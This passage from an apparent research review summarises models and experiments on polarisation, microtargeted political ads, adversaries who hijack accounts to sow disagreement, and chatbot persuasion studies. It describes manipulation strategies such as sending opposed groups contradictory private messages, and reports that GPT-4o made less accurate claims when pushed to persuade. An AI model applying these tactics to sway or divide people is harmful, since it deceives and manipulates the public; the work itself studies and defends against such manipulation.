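2. Ben's agreement with the ad is −0.29. Adding −0.29 times the ad to his opinions gives (−0.67, 0.87, −0.24), which rescales to (−0.60, 0.77, −0.21). He now dislikes the car, and he opposes climate action more than before.
3. Their agreement with each other falls to −0.63.

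The advertiser could instead link the car to a mixture of climate action and tax cuts, which both of them favour on balance.

| Ad | Anna's support for the car | Ben's support for the car | Agreement between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | −0.50 |
| Climate only | 0.33 | −0.21 | −0.63 |
| Climate and tax cuts | 0.22 | 0.22 | −0.13 |

If people buy the car when their support exceeds 0.2, the mixed ad sells two cars and brings Anna and Ben closer together. If they buy only above 0.3, the mixed ad sells none and the climate ad sells one, so the advertiser profits from the ad that divides them, even with no interest in dividing them. Hązła and colleagues prove that an ad designed for one person never leaves the two in greater agreement than the ad designed for both. When the two already agree somewhat, both ads bring them closer, so the risk of division is mainly where people already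 disagree.

A persuader who chooses messages strategically can still split the population. Hązła and colleagues consider one who knows everyone's opinions and can send unlimited messages. When opinions are evenly spread in a large population, the best strategy wins about half the people and sends the rest to the opposite extreme. It does little better than repeating one randomly chosen message.

Messages with no common aim also divide the population. If each message is random and reaches everyone, opinions almost certainly end in two opposite groups. Two rival senders usually produce a similar result, but the division is weaker when their messages have nothing in common. *Polarization in Geometric Opinion Dynamics* (2021) extends the results on random messages to a wider family of models.

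Later work shows that opinions can polarise without the senders. In *Inevitability of Polarization in Geometric Opinion Exchange* (2024), agents influence one another by rules of this kind and still polarise in a wide range of cases. Alidou, Baligács and Hązła (2025) proved in *Geometric opinion exchange polarizes in every dimension* that this happens for any number of topics, where earlier proofs covered only two. In these models, people who disagree on one topic end up disagreeing on all of them, which political scientists call issue alignment.

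The results depend heavily on how the model treats disagreement. A message and its exact opposite have the same effect in this model, so an ad attacking both electric cars and climate action would move Anna and Ben just as the climate ad does. Hązła and colleagues acknowledge that this might look cynical, and cite an experiment in which exposure to opposing views made people's beliefs more polarised. Other experiments have had mixed results on whether people react this way. The model also leaves out topics on which almost everyone agrees, which advertisers often use.

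Every ad in the model reaches everyone, and Hązła and colleagues leave targeting to future work. In the example, if only Anna saw the climate ad, Ben would not react against it, and their agreement would rise slightly, from −0.50 to −0.47. If Ben saw a different ad that linked the car to his own opinions, both would support the car at 0.33, and their agreement would rise to −0.33. This suggests that broadcasting a divisive message does more harm than targeting it, because a broadcast also reaches the people it antagonises.

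## Does it matter which users are targeted?

In models, a campaign that picks its recipients well wins more votes than one that sends the same number of messages to random users. The choice of recipients has less effect on the average opinion, and on some networks it has none. It has the most effect on division, since the same two sources can leave a population nearly united or clearly split, depending on whether their audiences match separate communities.

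### Choosing voters by their traits

*A method for evaluating cognitively informed micro-targeted campaign strategies* (Madsen and Pilditch, 2018) simulates an election between a candidate who chooses which voters to contact and a rival who contacts them at random. Each of the 10,000 voters has a preference between the two from 0 to 1, a probability of turning out, and ratings from 0 to 1 of each candidate's trustworthiness and expertise. The program draws each voter's numbers from bell curves.

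When a candidate contacts a voter, the voter updates the preference by Bayes' rule. If h is the claim that the candidate deserves support, then

P(h | message) = P(h) P(message | h) / [P(h) P(message | h) + P(not h) P(message | not h)]

The ratings determine how likely a candidate is assumed to be to endorse a claim if it is true and if it is false. Madsen had earlier estimated these probabilities from US voters, who expected a trustworthy expert to endorse a true claim 80% of the time and a false one 22% of the time. They expected a person who was neither trustworthy nor expert to endorse a true claim 18% of the time and a false one 71% of the time. A message from a distrusted candidate therefore counts as evidence against that candidate.

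The effect of a message depends on how the voter rates the candidate. If a voter's preference for a candidate is 0.57 and they rate the candidate 0.71 for trustworthiness and 0.63 for expertise, one message raises the preference to about 0.67. If the ratings are 0.3 and 0.4, the same message lowers it to 0.47, and the candidate loses the vote. With ratings of 0.5 the preference barely moves, which explains most of the results. A candidate with average ratings who contacts people at random repels about as many as they persuade, so extra messages gain very little.

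The targeted candidate contacts 20 voters a day for 50 days, choosing at random among those who meet three conditions:

- Their preference is between 0.25 and 0.75.
- Their average rating of the candidate is at least 0.5.
- Their probability of voting is above 0.5.

When ratings average 0.5, roughly 1,700 of the 10,000 voters qualify as targets. Madsen and Pilditch varied both candidates' average ratings and let the rival reach between 20 and 200 voters a day. They ran each combination 100 times, for 9,000 runs in total. When both candidates reached the same number of voters, the candidate who used targeting won under every combination of ratings.

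| Average rating of targeted candidate | Average rating of untargeted rival | What the rival needs to draw level |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.6 | About 4.7 times the reach |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | About 2.2 times the reach |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | Cannot draw level at any reach tested |

When voters generally disliked the untargeted candidate, reaching more of them made the result worse.

These figures probably overstate how well targeting works, because the campaign knows exactly each voter's preference, ratings and likelihood of voting. Madsen and Pilditch acknowledge that noisy data would lead a campaign to misclassify people. The selection rule is also flawed even with perfect data. A voter who rates the candidate 0.8 for expertise and 0.3 for trustworthiness passes the test, since the average is 0.55, but the formula moves that voter away from the candidate.

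*Targeting Your Preferences* (2021) extends the model to voters who care about up to three policies, each with its own weight. The targeted campaign now also chooses which policy to send a message about, picking the one that matters most to the voter among those on which the voter can still be persuaded. Its rival picks a policy at random. For example, a voter might be at 0.55 on the economy with a weight of 0.9, and at 0.2 on the environment with a weight of 0.3. The weighted distances from neutral are +0.045 and −0.09, so the voter favours the rival. If the voter rates the targeted candidate 0.71 and 0.63, as before, a message about the economy raises the voter's position on it to about 0.65 and wins the vote. A message about the environment raises the voter's position on it only to 0.27, which is not enough.

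Across 27,000 runs, the targeted campaign generally kept its advantage as voters became more complex. In the single-policy version, the rival overtook it only when voters found the rival credible and the rival reached about 2.5 times as many people. Adding policies slowed the rival's gains when it was popular and its losses when it was unpopular, because more of its messages were about subjects the recipient cared little about.

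Both papers measure votes won, not polarisation, and the voters they model never talk to one another. Their equations still suggest that an untargeted campaign would push opinions further apart than a targeted one. An untargeted campaign attracts voters who trust the candidate and repels those who don't, much as the climate ad for the electric car affected Anna and Ben. A targeted campaign mostly avoids the people who would react badly.

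### Telling opposed groups different things

A campaign can also use targeting to win over groups that want opposite things. Titova (2025), in *Targeted Advertising in Elections*, analyses a challenger who runs against a status quo. Policy outcomes lie on a scale from −1 to 1, with the status quo at 0. Voters do not know the outcome the challenger would bring, and all values are equally likely. The challenger can tell voters that the outcome lies within some range, which can be wide but must contain the true value.

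In Titova's example, left voters would most like an outcome of −0.2 and right voters one of 0.4, and the challenger needs both groups. A public message cannot win, because any information that makes one group prefer the challenger makes the other prefer the status quo. With private messages, the challenger can proceed as follows:

1. Left voters learn whether the outcome is between −0.4 and 0.2. If it is, their average squared distance from what they want is 0.04, the same as under the status quo, so they are willing to approve.
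2. Right voters learn whether it is between −0.4 and 0.8. If it is, their average squared distance is 0.16, again the same as under the status quo.
3. The challenger wins if both statements are true, which happens when the outcome is between −0.4 and 0.2.

This raises the probability of winning from 0% to 30%. Every such win leaves one group worse off than under the status quo, since outcomes below 0 hurt right voters and outcomes above 0 hurt left voters.

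The method depends on voters not seeing each other's ads. A right voter who saw the message for left voters would know that the outcome is at most 0.2 and probably negative, and would reject the challenger. Titova therefore recommends publishing all political ads. The messages must also contain facts that voters can verify, because promises alone would not persuade both sides. If most voters already like the status quo best, targeting cannot win the election.

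In Titova's model, a more divided electorate makes targeting more useful, because voters who are unhappier with the status quo accept vaguer promises. If the ideal outcome for voters on the right moves from 0.4 to 0.5, the challenger's probability of winning rises to about 34%. Targeting does not polarise voters in this model, since their preferences stay fixed and the opposed groups end up voting the same way.

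### Choosing users by their current opinion

Targeting users by their current opinions can split a one-sided population into two camps. *Manipulating Collective Opinion through Social Network Intervention* by Hata, Lambiotte and colleagues (2025) models each opinion as a number whose sign gives the user's side and whose size gives the opinion's strength. Opinions fade towards 0 unless contacts reinforce them, and contacts influence a user only if their opinions are within a confidence bound d of the user's own.

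The researchers simulated 400 users on a random network with about 20 links each. With d = 1 and a moderately controversial issue, everyone becomes neutral if the interaction strength K is below 20. Above 20, the population ends up mostly on one side. Above about 43, it can also settle into two opposed camps, depending on the starting opinions.

Hata and colleagues then started with a population that was almost entirely on the negative side. They applied a positive push to every user whose opinion was below a cutoff, and to no one else. The population split into a positive camp and a negative camp. The gap arises because the push reaches only some users; pushing everyone equally would keep their opinions close together. The two camps hold milder views than the single camp they replace because fewer people reinforce each user's opinion. By the paper's equations, at K = 50 a single camp settles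 about 2.5 from neutral, while two equal camps settle about 0.9 on either side.

Merging two camps into one required no information about users. A temporary cut in interactions, which a platform could make by hiding posts or removing links, made the population one-sided, and it stayed that way after the researchers restored the original settings. However, the platform cannot choose which side wins with this method.

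### The Friedkin–Johnsen model

To study choice by network position, researchers often use the Friedkin–Johnsen model, in which people never fully give up their own view. Each agent has a private opinion s, which stays fixed, and an expressed opinion z, which others see. At each step, the expressed opinion becomes a weighted average of the agent's private opinion and the neighbours' expressed opinions:

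zᵢ → (sᵢ + Σⱼ wᵢⱼzⱼ) / (1 + Σⱼ wᵢⱼ)

Here wᵢⱼ is the strength of the tie between agents i and j. Private opinions play the same role as the fixed sources in Taylor's model, so disagreement can last indefinitely.

Suppose Eli is friends with Dana and with Fay, who don't know each other. All ties have strength 1, and all three people have a private opinion of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. A hostile sender takes over one account. The table compares two cases. In one, the sender changes the account's private opinion to 1, but the account keeps responding to its friends. In the other, the account always posts 1.

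| Account taken over | Final opinions of Dana, Eli and Fay | Average | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Dana's, still responds | 0.81, 0.63, 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.21 |
| Eli's, still responds | 0.63, 0.75, 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.12 |
| Dana's, always posts 1 | 1.00, 0.70, 0.60 | 0.77 | 0.34 |
| Eli's, always posts 1 | 0.75, 1.00, 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.24 |

If the account still responds to others, the average opinion is the same whichever account the sender takes over. This holds for any network with mutual ties, because the average expressed opinion equals the average private opinion. Position affects only how unequally the change spreads, and the poorly connected Dana is the better target for causing division. If the account never responds, position affects the average too. Eli, who has more friends, is then the better target for winning people over, while Dana is still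 the better target for dividing them.

In *The Impact of External Sources on the Friedkin-Johnsen Model*, Out, Tu and colleagues (2024) show that media sources can shift opinion far more if they never adapt to their audience. They add sources whose opinion is a proportion γ above or below the average. A single source that adapts, as an ordinary user does, multiplies the total of all opinions by at most 1 + (1 + γ)/n, where n is the number of users. With γ = 0.5 and 1,000 users, that is an increase of at most 0.15%. A source that never adapts and reaches everyone can raise the average from 0.5 to about 0.7, if its pull on each user is about four times that of the user's own private opinion.

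A source that never changes its opinion gains much more from choosing the right target when links are unevenly distributed. Take 100 people with private opinions of 0.5, where one person has links to all the others and nobody else has any other links. If the central account always posts 1, the average opinion rises to 0.75. If any other account does so, the average rises only to 0.51. If everyone were linked to everyone else, every account would be equally useful. Popular accounts are thus natural targets, though Tarantino and colleagues compare seven rules for selecting accounts, including some based on a person's position between others. In *Manipulating Opinions in Social Networks With Community Structure*, Bolzern, Colombo and Piccardi find that this inequality in numbers of links is key to making online platforms vulnerable to very effective attacks that take little effort.

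### Attacks that aim only at disagreement

Some senders want people to disagree and do not care which side gains. *Network disruption* (Chen and Rácz, 2020) studies an adversary who takes over k accounts and changes their private opinions. Everyone then updates as usual in the Friedkin–Johnsen model. The paper measures disagreement, the sum of squared differences between connected people, and what it calls polarisation, the sum of squared distances from the average opinion. A few extreme accounts raise the polarisation sum even if everyone else agrees, so a higher value does not necessarily mean two large camps.

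They prove that the adversary should always move an account to one of the two extremes, because both measures are sums of squares, which grow fastest at the ends of the scale. They also prove that k accounts cannot raise polarisation by more than 3k. If 10,000 users agree on everything and an adversary takes over 100 accounts, spread can rise to at most 0.35, well below the 0.63 for evenly scattered opinions. This limit includes the hijacked accounts' own opinions, so ordinary users may account for only part of any rise.

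Chen and Rácz then compared ways of choosing the accounts on three types of artificial network and on data from Reddit and Twitter:

- A greedy algorithm tested every account at each step and took the one that increased the measure most. This performed best, but it requires knowing everyone's private opinion and the whole network.
- Taking over the accounts with opinions closest to the average was often nearly as good.
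- They also tested choosing the best-connected accounts and choosing accounts at random.

In almost all settings, the damage grew in proportion to k. Random choice also produced this growth in several settings, though not in all.

A small example suggests why centrists are useful targets. Suppose four people are at 0, two at 0.5 and four at 1, and ignore their influence on one another. The polarisation sum is 2. Moving one person from 0.5 to 1 raises it to about 2.2, whereas moving one person from 1 to 0 lowers it to 1.9, because it makes the two camps unequal. A sender can often guess who is a centrist from public information. The targeted candidate also chooses people with middling preferences, although to win votes rather than to create discord as this adversary does.

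According to Starnini and colleagues, *Adversaries with Limited Information in the Friedkin–Johnsen Model* (2023) found that someone who knows only who is connected to whom, and not anyone's opinion, can identify influential users and increase disagreement, even when the network is not very polarised to begin with. An adversary could realistically have this information, because platforms often reveal connections through follower lists.

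In *Adversarial Perturbations of Opinion Dynamics in Networks*, Gaitonde, Kleinberg and Tardos (2020) ask which networks are vulnerable to an adversary who changes people's private opinions. The population starts in consensus, and the adversary has a fixed budget to change many opinions a little or a few a lot. The question is difficult because people influence one another and come to agree through the same ties along which they disagree.

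The adversary's best strategy therefore depends on the weight t that people give to each neighbour relative to their own private view. For Dana, Eli and Fay, setting Eli against the other two creates the most disagreement if t is below 0.58. If t is higher, Eli's friends would pull him back too strongly, and setting Dana against Fay while leaving Eli in the middle creates more. The same applies to larger networks, where disagreements between friends persist if peers have little influence, but only differences between loosely connected groups persist if peers have much influence.

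The vulnerability of a divided network is easiest to see with two equal groups. Let c be the total strength of each person's ties to the other group. If the adversary plants a difference between the groups' private opinions, the difference between their expressed opinions is

1 / (1 + 2c)

of its size. With c = 0.1, the groups keep 83% of the planted difference, and with c = 1 they keep 33%. In a complete graph of 100 people with ties of strength 1, c = 50 and they keep 1%. The number of ties within each group makes no difference. A complete graph therefore resists this attack almost entirely, while a network of separate communities hardly resists it at all.

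Gaitonde and colleagues also consider people who form opinions online but argue with family, neighbours and coworkers offline. Suppose two online communities have no contact with each other and hold different opinions, but everyone within each community agrees. Online friends would never disagree, but if each person's offline contacts come from both communities, the same opinions cause conflict throughout the offline network. The researchers show that an adversary gains much more power when the online and offline networks have very different community boundaries, although in a few special cases a difference between the networks reduces that power.

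They also study a defender who can make selected people harder to influence, for example through media literacy programmes. The defender has limited protection to distribute and expects the adversary to respond as effectively as possible. An efficient algorithm finds the best distribution for many versions of this problem.

### Matching audiences to communities

Even if two sources reach the same number of users, the division they cause depends on which users these are. Out and colleagues analyse a network where each user follows exactly one of two sources, one above the average opinion and one below it. If everyone has the same number of links, the average opinion changes by a factor of

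1 + γ(2r − 1) × b / (1 + b)

where r is the share of users who follow the higher source, and b is a source's pull on a user relative to the user's private opinion. The formula contains the number of followers but not their positions, so no choice of followers beats any other of the same size. Simulations on Facebook networks and on networks with hubs gave results close to the paper's theory.

Small advantages can build up as the sources move on to new topics, if users' final opinions on one topic become their private opinions on the next. Suppose opinions initially average 0.5, γ = 0.5 and b = 4.2. Pushing the average above 0.67 takes about four topics if 60% of users follow the higher source, and about 36 if 51% do.

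When the sources are equally strong, the average does not change at all, but users' positions still determine the division. Suppose each user has 20 friends, and the sources stand at 0.75 and 0.25. The paper's formula gives the long-run gap between the two audiences:

| How the audiences overlap with friendships | Gap between the audiences |
|---|---|
| Half of each user's friends follow the other source | 0.09 |
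| One of each user's 20 friends follows the other source | 0.34 |

The gap is nearly four times as large when audiences match communities, with the same sources, number of followers and average opinion. The voter model with two communities behaves similarly.

Bolzern and colleagues find that communities hinder a sender who wants to reach the whole population but amplify the effect when the target is one community. *Rewiring the Majority* (2026) finds that the median opinion, the position of the person in the middle, which matters in a majority vote, was lower when people with favourable opinions all belonged to one community than when the same number were scattered across the network. Adding a few well-chosen links out of that community then moved the median more than adding links did when the favourable people were scattered. A sender who can influence whom users follow might therefore prefer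 a concentrated base of supporters.

*Opinion Polarization in LLM-Based Social Networks* (2026), which uses language models to simulate users, gives a rule for choosing among communities when a sender is limited to a few accounts. The rule scores each community by multiplying its size by 1 minus the strength of its average opinion, so a community of 500 with an average of 0.2 scores 400 and one of 1,000 with an average of 0.7 scores 300. It then selects well-connected members whose opinions lean the same way as their community's. The rule combines network position and opinion, which most of the models above treat separately.

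### Information gerrymandering

People may also change their votes depending on whose intentions they can see. Alexander Stewart and colleagues tested this with a voting game in *Information gerrymandering and undemocratic decisions* (2019). They divided players into two parties and placed them on a network that determined whose voting intentions each player could see. Players earned more if their own party won, but deadlock was the worst outcome for everyone, so they also had a reason to compromise.

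Stewart and colleagues found that the way players were connected could bias the result towards one party even when the parties were the same size and every player had the same influence. They call this information gerrymandering, after the practice of drawing electoral districts to waste the other side's votes.

In a small example network, parties A and B have nine members each. Everyone observes five people and is observed by five.

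| Players | Whom each of them observes |
|---|---|
| All 9 members of A | 3 from A, 2 from B |
| 6 members of B | 3 from A, 2 from B |
| 3 members of B | 5 from B |

Party B wastes much of its influence on three members who already agree with it, while every other player sees a narrow majority for A. If players follow the majority they see, six members of B switch and A leads by 15 to 3. The remaining three members of B then mostly see people who have switched, so they switch too.

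Stewart and colleagues confirmed the predicted effects in experiments with 2,520 people. They also showed that a few zealots in the right places can produce the same bias. When both parties arrange the network in their own favour, the group tends to end in deadlock, the closest this game comes to polarisation. The researchers found similar patterns in online political discussions before US federal elections and in records of which legislators co-sponsored bills. The experiments are stronger evidence than a simulation that people respond to the mix of opinions around them. However, players had a few minutes, money at stake and an assigned party, so the experiments do not show that the same arrangement would change strongly held views.

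### One deceptive broadcaster and three kinds of network

In *Mass Manipulation in Simulated Social Networks*, Kainz, Sulik and colleagues (2026) examine a manipulator who chooses targets by their traits on different networks. The 50 agents range in honesty from 0% to 100%. They talk about how honest each of them is and estimate one another's honesty by Bayesian reasoning. Liars give themselves away in 10% of their lies. One agent, the broadcaster, always lies and tries to convince everyone that it is honest.

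When the broadcaster addresses several agents at once, it prefers to target those it considers honest, and it praises itself. In private conversations, it prefers agents it considers dishonest and flatters them. They tend to return the praise, which makes them useful for spreading it.

The researchers compared populations in which ordinary agents mostly discussed familiar agents with populations in which they chose whom to discuss at random. They ran each case 100 times for 300 rounds on three types of network. In a small-world network, most agents have a small circle of contacts but can reach everyone else in a few steps. In a ring network, agents have only one or two close contacts, and in a dense network they talk to anyone. The table shows the broadcaster's reputation, which would be 0 if agents estimated it correctly.

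| Network | Familiar topics | Random topics |
|---|---|---|
| Small-world | Often above 0.95 | About 0.1 |
| Ring | Sometimes near 1, often below 0.2 | About 0.2 |
| Dense | Usually 0.5 to 0.95 | About 0.1 |

When topics were familiar, an ordinary agent who always lied typically had a reputation of about 0.4, so the broadcaster's strategy helped on small-world and dense networks but was risky on ring networks.

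With familiar topics, whether the same propaganda strategy polarised opinion depended on the network. On small-world networks, agents often changed their opinion of the broadcaster, but most agreed at any given time. On rings, polarisation was high when the broadcaster's reputation was high, because agents close to the broadcaster believed it while those further along the chain heard mainly from one another. On dense networks, opinions shifted slowly and together.

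When agents chose topics at random, the broadcaster's propaganda failed even though it remained as central as before. Agents spent more time learning about everyone else, which helped them judge whose praise to trust. On small-world networks, the broadcaster's reputation fell even when only a quarter of the agents chose topics at random, and those agents formed the most accurate opinions. On rings, the share of agents who did so made little difference to the average. On dense networks, random topics sometimes increased polarisation, because agents now had informed and differing opinions about many people, though they still agreed about the broadcaster.

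Every topic in this model is whether a particular person is honest, and direct observation eventually exposes a liar. Political claims often lack such a check, and Kainz and colleagues caution that identity and moral conviction, which the model leaves out, could make people respond differently to a wider range of topics. The model also has only one manipulator, so it cannot show whether spreading attention more widely would help against several competing campaigns.

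## How much does fitting a political message to the individual add?

In most experiments, fitting a political message to the individual adds little to its effect. In the largest test, giving a chatbot personal details about each participant moved opinion by an extra 0.4 percentage points, while a typical conversation moved it by about 9 points. Prompting the chatbot to supply more facts added about five times as much as the personal details did.

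Targeting plays a larger role in the opinion models, but these mostly vary who receives a message. In Madsen and Pilditch's model, for example, the candidate who used targeting won by avoiding voters who would react badly. The experiments in this section keep the audience fixed and vary the content, so they test only whether a campaign gains from tailoring its message to the individual.

### What a tailored message has to beat

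Suppose a campaign has three ads to raise support for a policy, and half of its audience is under 45. This invented table shows how many percentage points each ad adds to support.

| Ad | Younger people | Older people | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs | 5 | 3 | 4.0 |
| Health | 2 | 4 | 3.0 |
| Fairness | 1 | 2 | 1.5 |

A tailored campaign would show the jobs ad to younger people and the health ad to older people, raising support by 4.5 points on average. How much tailoring adds depends on the campaign it is compared with.

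| Tailored ads compared with | Effect of the alternative | Apparent gain from tailoring |
|---|---|---|
| No ad | 0 | 4.5 |
| The ad meant for the other group | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| An ad picked at random | 2.8 | 1.7 |
| The best single ad for everyone | 4.0 | 0.5 |

A campaign that knows nothing about individuals can still test its ads on a sample and show everyone the winner. Personal data is therefore worth half a point here, not 4.5. In general,

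gain = Σ_g w_g max_a e(a, g) − max_a Σ_g w_g e(a, g)

where w_g is the share of the audience in group g and e(a, g) is the effect of ad a on that group. The first term picks the best ad for each group, and the second picks one ad for everyone. The gain is zero if the same ad is best in every group, even when some groups respond much more strongly than others. If the health ad moved older people by 3 points and not 4, they would do just as well with the jobs ad, and tailoring would add nothing.

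The formula also assumes that the campaign knows these effects, but in practice the campaign has to estimate them. If it mistakenly sent older people the fairness ad, the average effect would be 3.5 points, less than if it sent everyone the jobs ad. Dividing the audience more finely raises the possible gain but leaves fewer test subjects in each group, which makes such mistakes more likely.

### Early experiments that seem to disagree

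Tappin, Wittenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the potential persuasive returns to political microtargeting*, compared microtargeted ads with the best single ad. They first tested a set of ads on a sample of the public to learn which worked for whom. According to a summary by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, they then randomly assigned more than 5,000 people to four groups. One was a control group, one saw ads chosen by combinations of age, gender and party, one saw ads picked at random from the same set, and one saw the ad that had done best overall in the pretest.

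Choosing the ad by one trait was about 70% more persuasive than showing everyone the single best ad, according to MIT News, but using more traits brought no further benefit. David Rand, one of the researchers, therefore said that "we didn't find much evidence that microtargeting works", by which he meant targeting by several traits at once. Targeting by one trait, which did work, was closer to old-fashioned segmentation, such as showing one ad to Democrats and another to Republicans.

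This gain depended on the issue. According to the summary in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026), all the strategies moved opinion on a universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, but only targeted ads clearly shifted opinion on an immigration policy. The 70% is an average gain in immediate policy support, and Tappin and colleagues did not measure whether opinions ended up further apart.

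A year later, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, found no gain from tailoring. They asked 8,587 Americans for ten facts about themselves, including age, religion, occupation and party. GPT-4 wrote messages of about 200 words, each on one of four issues. Some participants received a message tailored to between one and nine of their actual traits. Others received one tailored to traits they didn't have, or one written without any personal information. A control group read nothing. The table shows the shift in support relative to the control group, in percentage points.

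| Issue | Tailored to true traits | Tailored to wrong traits | Not tailored |
|---|---|---|---|
| China sanctions | 7.3 | 4.2 | 11.9 |
| NATO support | 5.6 | 1.0 | 8.4 |
| Digital privacy | 8.0 | 8.0 | 6.4 |
| Renewable energy | 0.4 | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| Weighted average | 4.8 | 3.1 | 6.2 |

On average, the untailored messages did slightly better than the tailored ones, although the difference could be due to chance. They did clearly better on China and NATO. On digital privacy, a message written for somebody else worked as well as one written for the reader. Tailoring a message to nine of the reader's traits worked no better than tailoring it to one.

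Hackenburg and Margetts suggest that the strongest case for a policy may be the same for most people. GPT-4 may also have misjudged what particular groups believe, or written to a stereotype. Participants were 3 percentage points more likely to think an AI had written a message if it was tailored. The experiment measured average opinion straight after reading, so it can't show whether the messages had lasting effects or polarised opinion.

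Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024), in *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, reached the opposite conclusion with a different design. They matched ads to one personality trait, openness to experience, meaning how much a person seeks novelty. In two studies, 440 and 804 people in Britain rated ten real Facebook political ads for persuasiveness on a scale from 1 to 5. In two more studies of about 800 people each, participants rated versions of ads that GPT-3 or ChatGPT had rewritten to suit people high or low in openness.

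People gave higher ratings to ads that matched their personality. Each standard deviation of mismatch lowered the rating by 0.07 to 0.08 for the real ads, 0.03 for the ChatGPT versions and 0.01 for the GPT-3 versions, though the last effect narrowly missed statistical significance. Simchon and colleagues estimate that replacing a typical mismatch with a perfect match would lead 2,490 more people out of every 100,000 to rate the ad above the middle of the scale. They call this persuasion, but it doesn't mean that anyone changes an opinion or a vote. They cite a meta-analysis that found a correlation of 0.41 between such ratings and measures of attitude or intention, so the ratings are informative but can't replace measuring opinion.

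The three results are compatible once the comparisons are side by side.

| Experiment | How the researchers tailored | What tailoring had to beat | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tappin and colleagues | Chose among ads they had pretested | The best ad from the pretest | Support for a policy |
| Hackenburg and Margetts | GPT-4 guessed what would appeal | GPT-4's general attempt, with no pretest | Support for a policy |
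| Simchon and colleagues | Matched the ad's style to personality | A poorer match | Rated persuasiveness |

Tappin and colleagues could tailor using evidence about which ad worked for whom, while GPT-4 could only guess. Hackenburg and Margetts call their untailored message the "best message", but it had not won any test. A general message chosen by testing would probably have beaten the tailored ones by more. Simchon and colleagues showed that ads persuade less when they match the person poorly. This does not mean that a matched ad beats the best single ad, because one ad may be the most persuasive for everybody even if it suits some people better than others.

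In *Our intuitions about political advertising are poor*, Stafford notes that the differences between ads and between people are far larger than the effect of matching ads to individuals. He adds that campaign staff tend to assume that what persuades them will also persuade less political voters. A campaign might therefore gain more from testing its general ads than from personalising them.

Later studies show the same split. Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024), in *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, found across four studies with 1,788 people that ChatGPT messages matched to a psychological profile were more influential than non-personalised ones. Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025), in *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, found that personality-matched ads kept their advantage even with pop-up warnings.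 But when Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, measured attitudes themselves, they found that a single generic AI message moved opinion about as much as a tailored one. Most of the messages they tested moved people 2.5 to 4 points away from their original position.

### Personal data in a live debate

A prewritten message cannot respond to its reader, so tailoring might matter more in conversation. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, tested this with 900 people in 600 short debates. Each participant argued an assigned side of a question, such as whether students should wear school uniforms, against either another participant or GPT-4. Half of the human opponents and half of the GPT-4 opponents saw the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political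 party.

After about ten minutes, participants rated their agreement with the proposition again on a five-point scale. The researchers compared the odds that participants ended closer to their opponent's side with the odds in ordinary debates between two people.

| Opponent | Change in odds | Distinguishable from chance? |
|---|---|---|
| Person with the participant's details | −15.7% | No |
| GPT-4 without details | +21.9% | No |
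| GPT-4 with details | +81.2% | Yes |

When GPT-4 with personal details and a person without them differed in persuasiveness, GPT-4 was more persuasive 64% of the time. This is evidence that GPT-4 with personal data can beat ordinary people in a debate. It is weaker evidence that tailoring helps, because GPT-4 without the data also did somewhat better than people.

Comparing the two GPT-4 conditions isolates the effect of the personal data. The original 2025 article reported a significant difference between them (P = 0.04), but this came from a calculation error. According to the *Author Correction* by Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), personal data raised the odds by 48.7% (95% confidence interval −2.9% to +127.6%, P = 0.07). The data could have made no difference or more than doubled the odds, and the experiment was too small to tell.

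Salvi and colleagues also found signs of backfire. People tended to end up more attached to the side they had argued, except when their opponent was GPT-4 with access to their personal data. This resembles the repulsion rule, but a simpler explanation is that they had just spent ten minutes defending that side, and stating a view can harden it even if the opponent has no influence. The study measured opinion only once after the debate and did not measure the distance between participants' opinions.

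GPT-4 was also at a disadvantage in these debates because its instructions limited it to one or two sentences at each stage. Later experiments removed such limits, and the amount a chatbot could say mattered a great deal.

### What makes a chatbot persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments large enough to compare personalisation with other ways of making a chatbot more persuasive. In these experiments, 76,977 adults in Britain talked to one of 19 language models, which tried to persuade them of a position on one of 707 issues. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average.

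The researchers personalised the chatbots in three ways:

- They put the participant's initial opinion, and the reasons the participant had given for it, into the model's instructions.
- They trained models on earlier conversations that included such information, along with nine further details such as age, party and trust in AI.
- They trained a second model, called a reward model, to predict from the same information which of several candidate replies would persuade the person most.

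Across all three methods, personalisation added 0.43 points (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64), and no method added more than 1 point. The interval excludes zero, so the effect is real, but it is small compared with the effects of the other changes the researchers tested.

| Change to the chatbot | Added effect, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Personal information about the participant | 0.43 |
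| Reward model, added to commercial models | 0.63 |
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.59 |
| Instruction to argue with facts and evidence | 2.29 |
| Reward model, added to open-source models | 2.32 |
| Conversation, compared with a written message (GPT-4o) | 2.94 |
| Newer version of GPT-4o, compared with an older one | 3.50 |

The two versions of GPT-4o were probably similar in size and differed in how OpenAI trained them after the initial stage. That difference increased persuasion about eight times as much as personal information did. The reward model raised the effect of a small open-source model that can run on a laptop from about 6 to 9 points, making it as persuasive as the older GPT-4o. A sender without much money could therefore get more persuasion for its money by training a model than by buying data on its audience.

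A chatbot without a profile can still respond to what a person writes, so every conversation in the experiment involved some fitting to the individual. The small effect of personalisation, 0.43 points, is what a profile adds to that. Responding to what people write may well explain part of the conversation's advantage over a written message, but the experiment did not isolate the effect of these responses.

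Chatbots that made more factual claims were generally more persuasive. Each additional claim that a fact-checker could verify was associated with a gain of 0.30 points in persuasion, and the number of claims explained 44% of the variation between conditions. The strategies that most resemble tailoring, such as appealing to a person's own moral values or first drawing out their views, did worse than a simple instruction to be persuasive.

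The claims did not have to be true to persuade people. The newer GPT-4o's claims were accurate 62% of the time when researchers told it to use information, compared with 78% otherwise. Inaccuracy seems to be a side effect of making more claims rather than a source of persuasion, since a model told to invent information was no more persuasive than one without that instruction.
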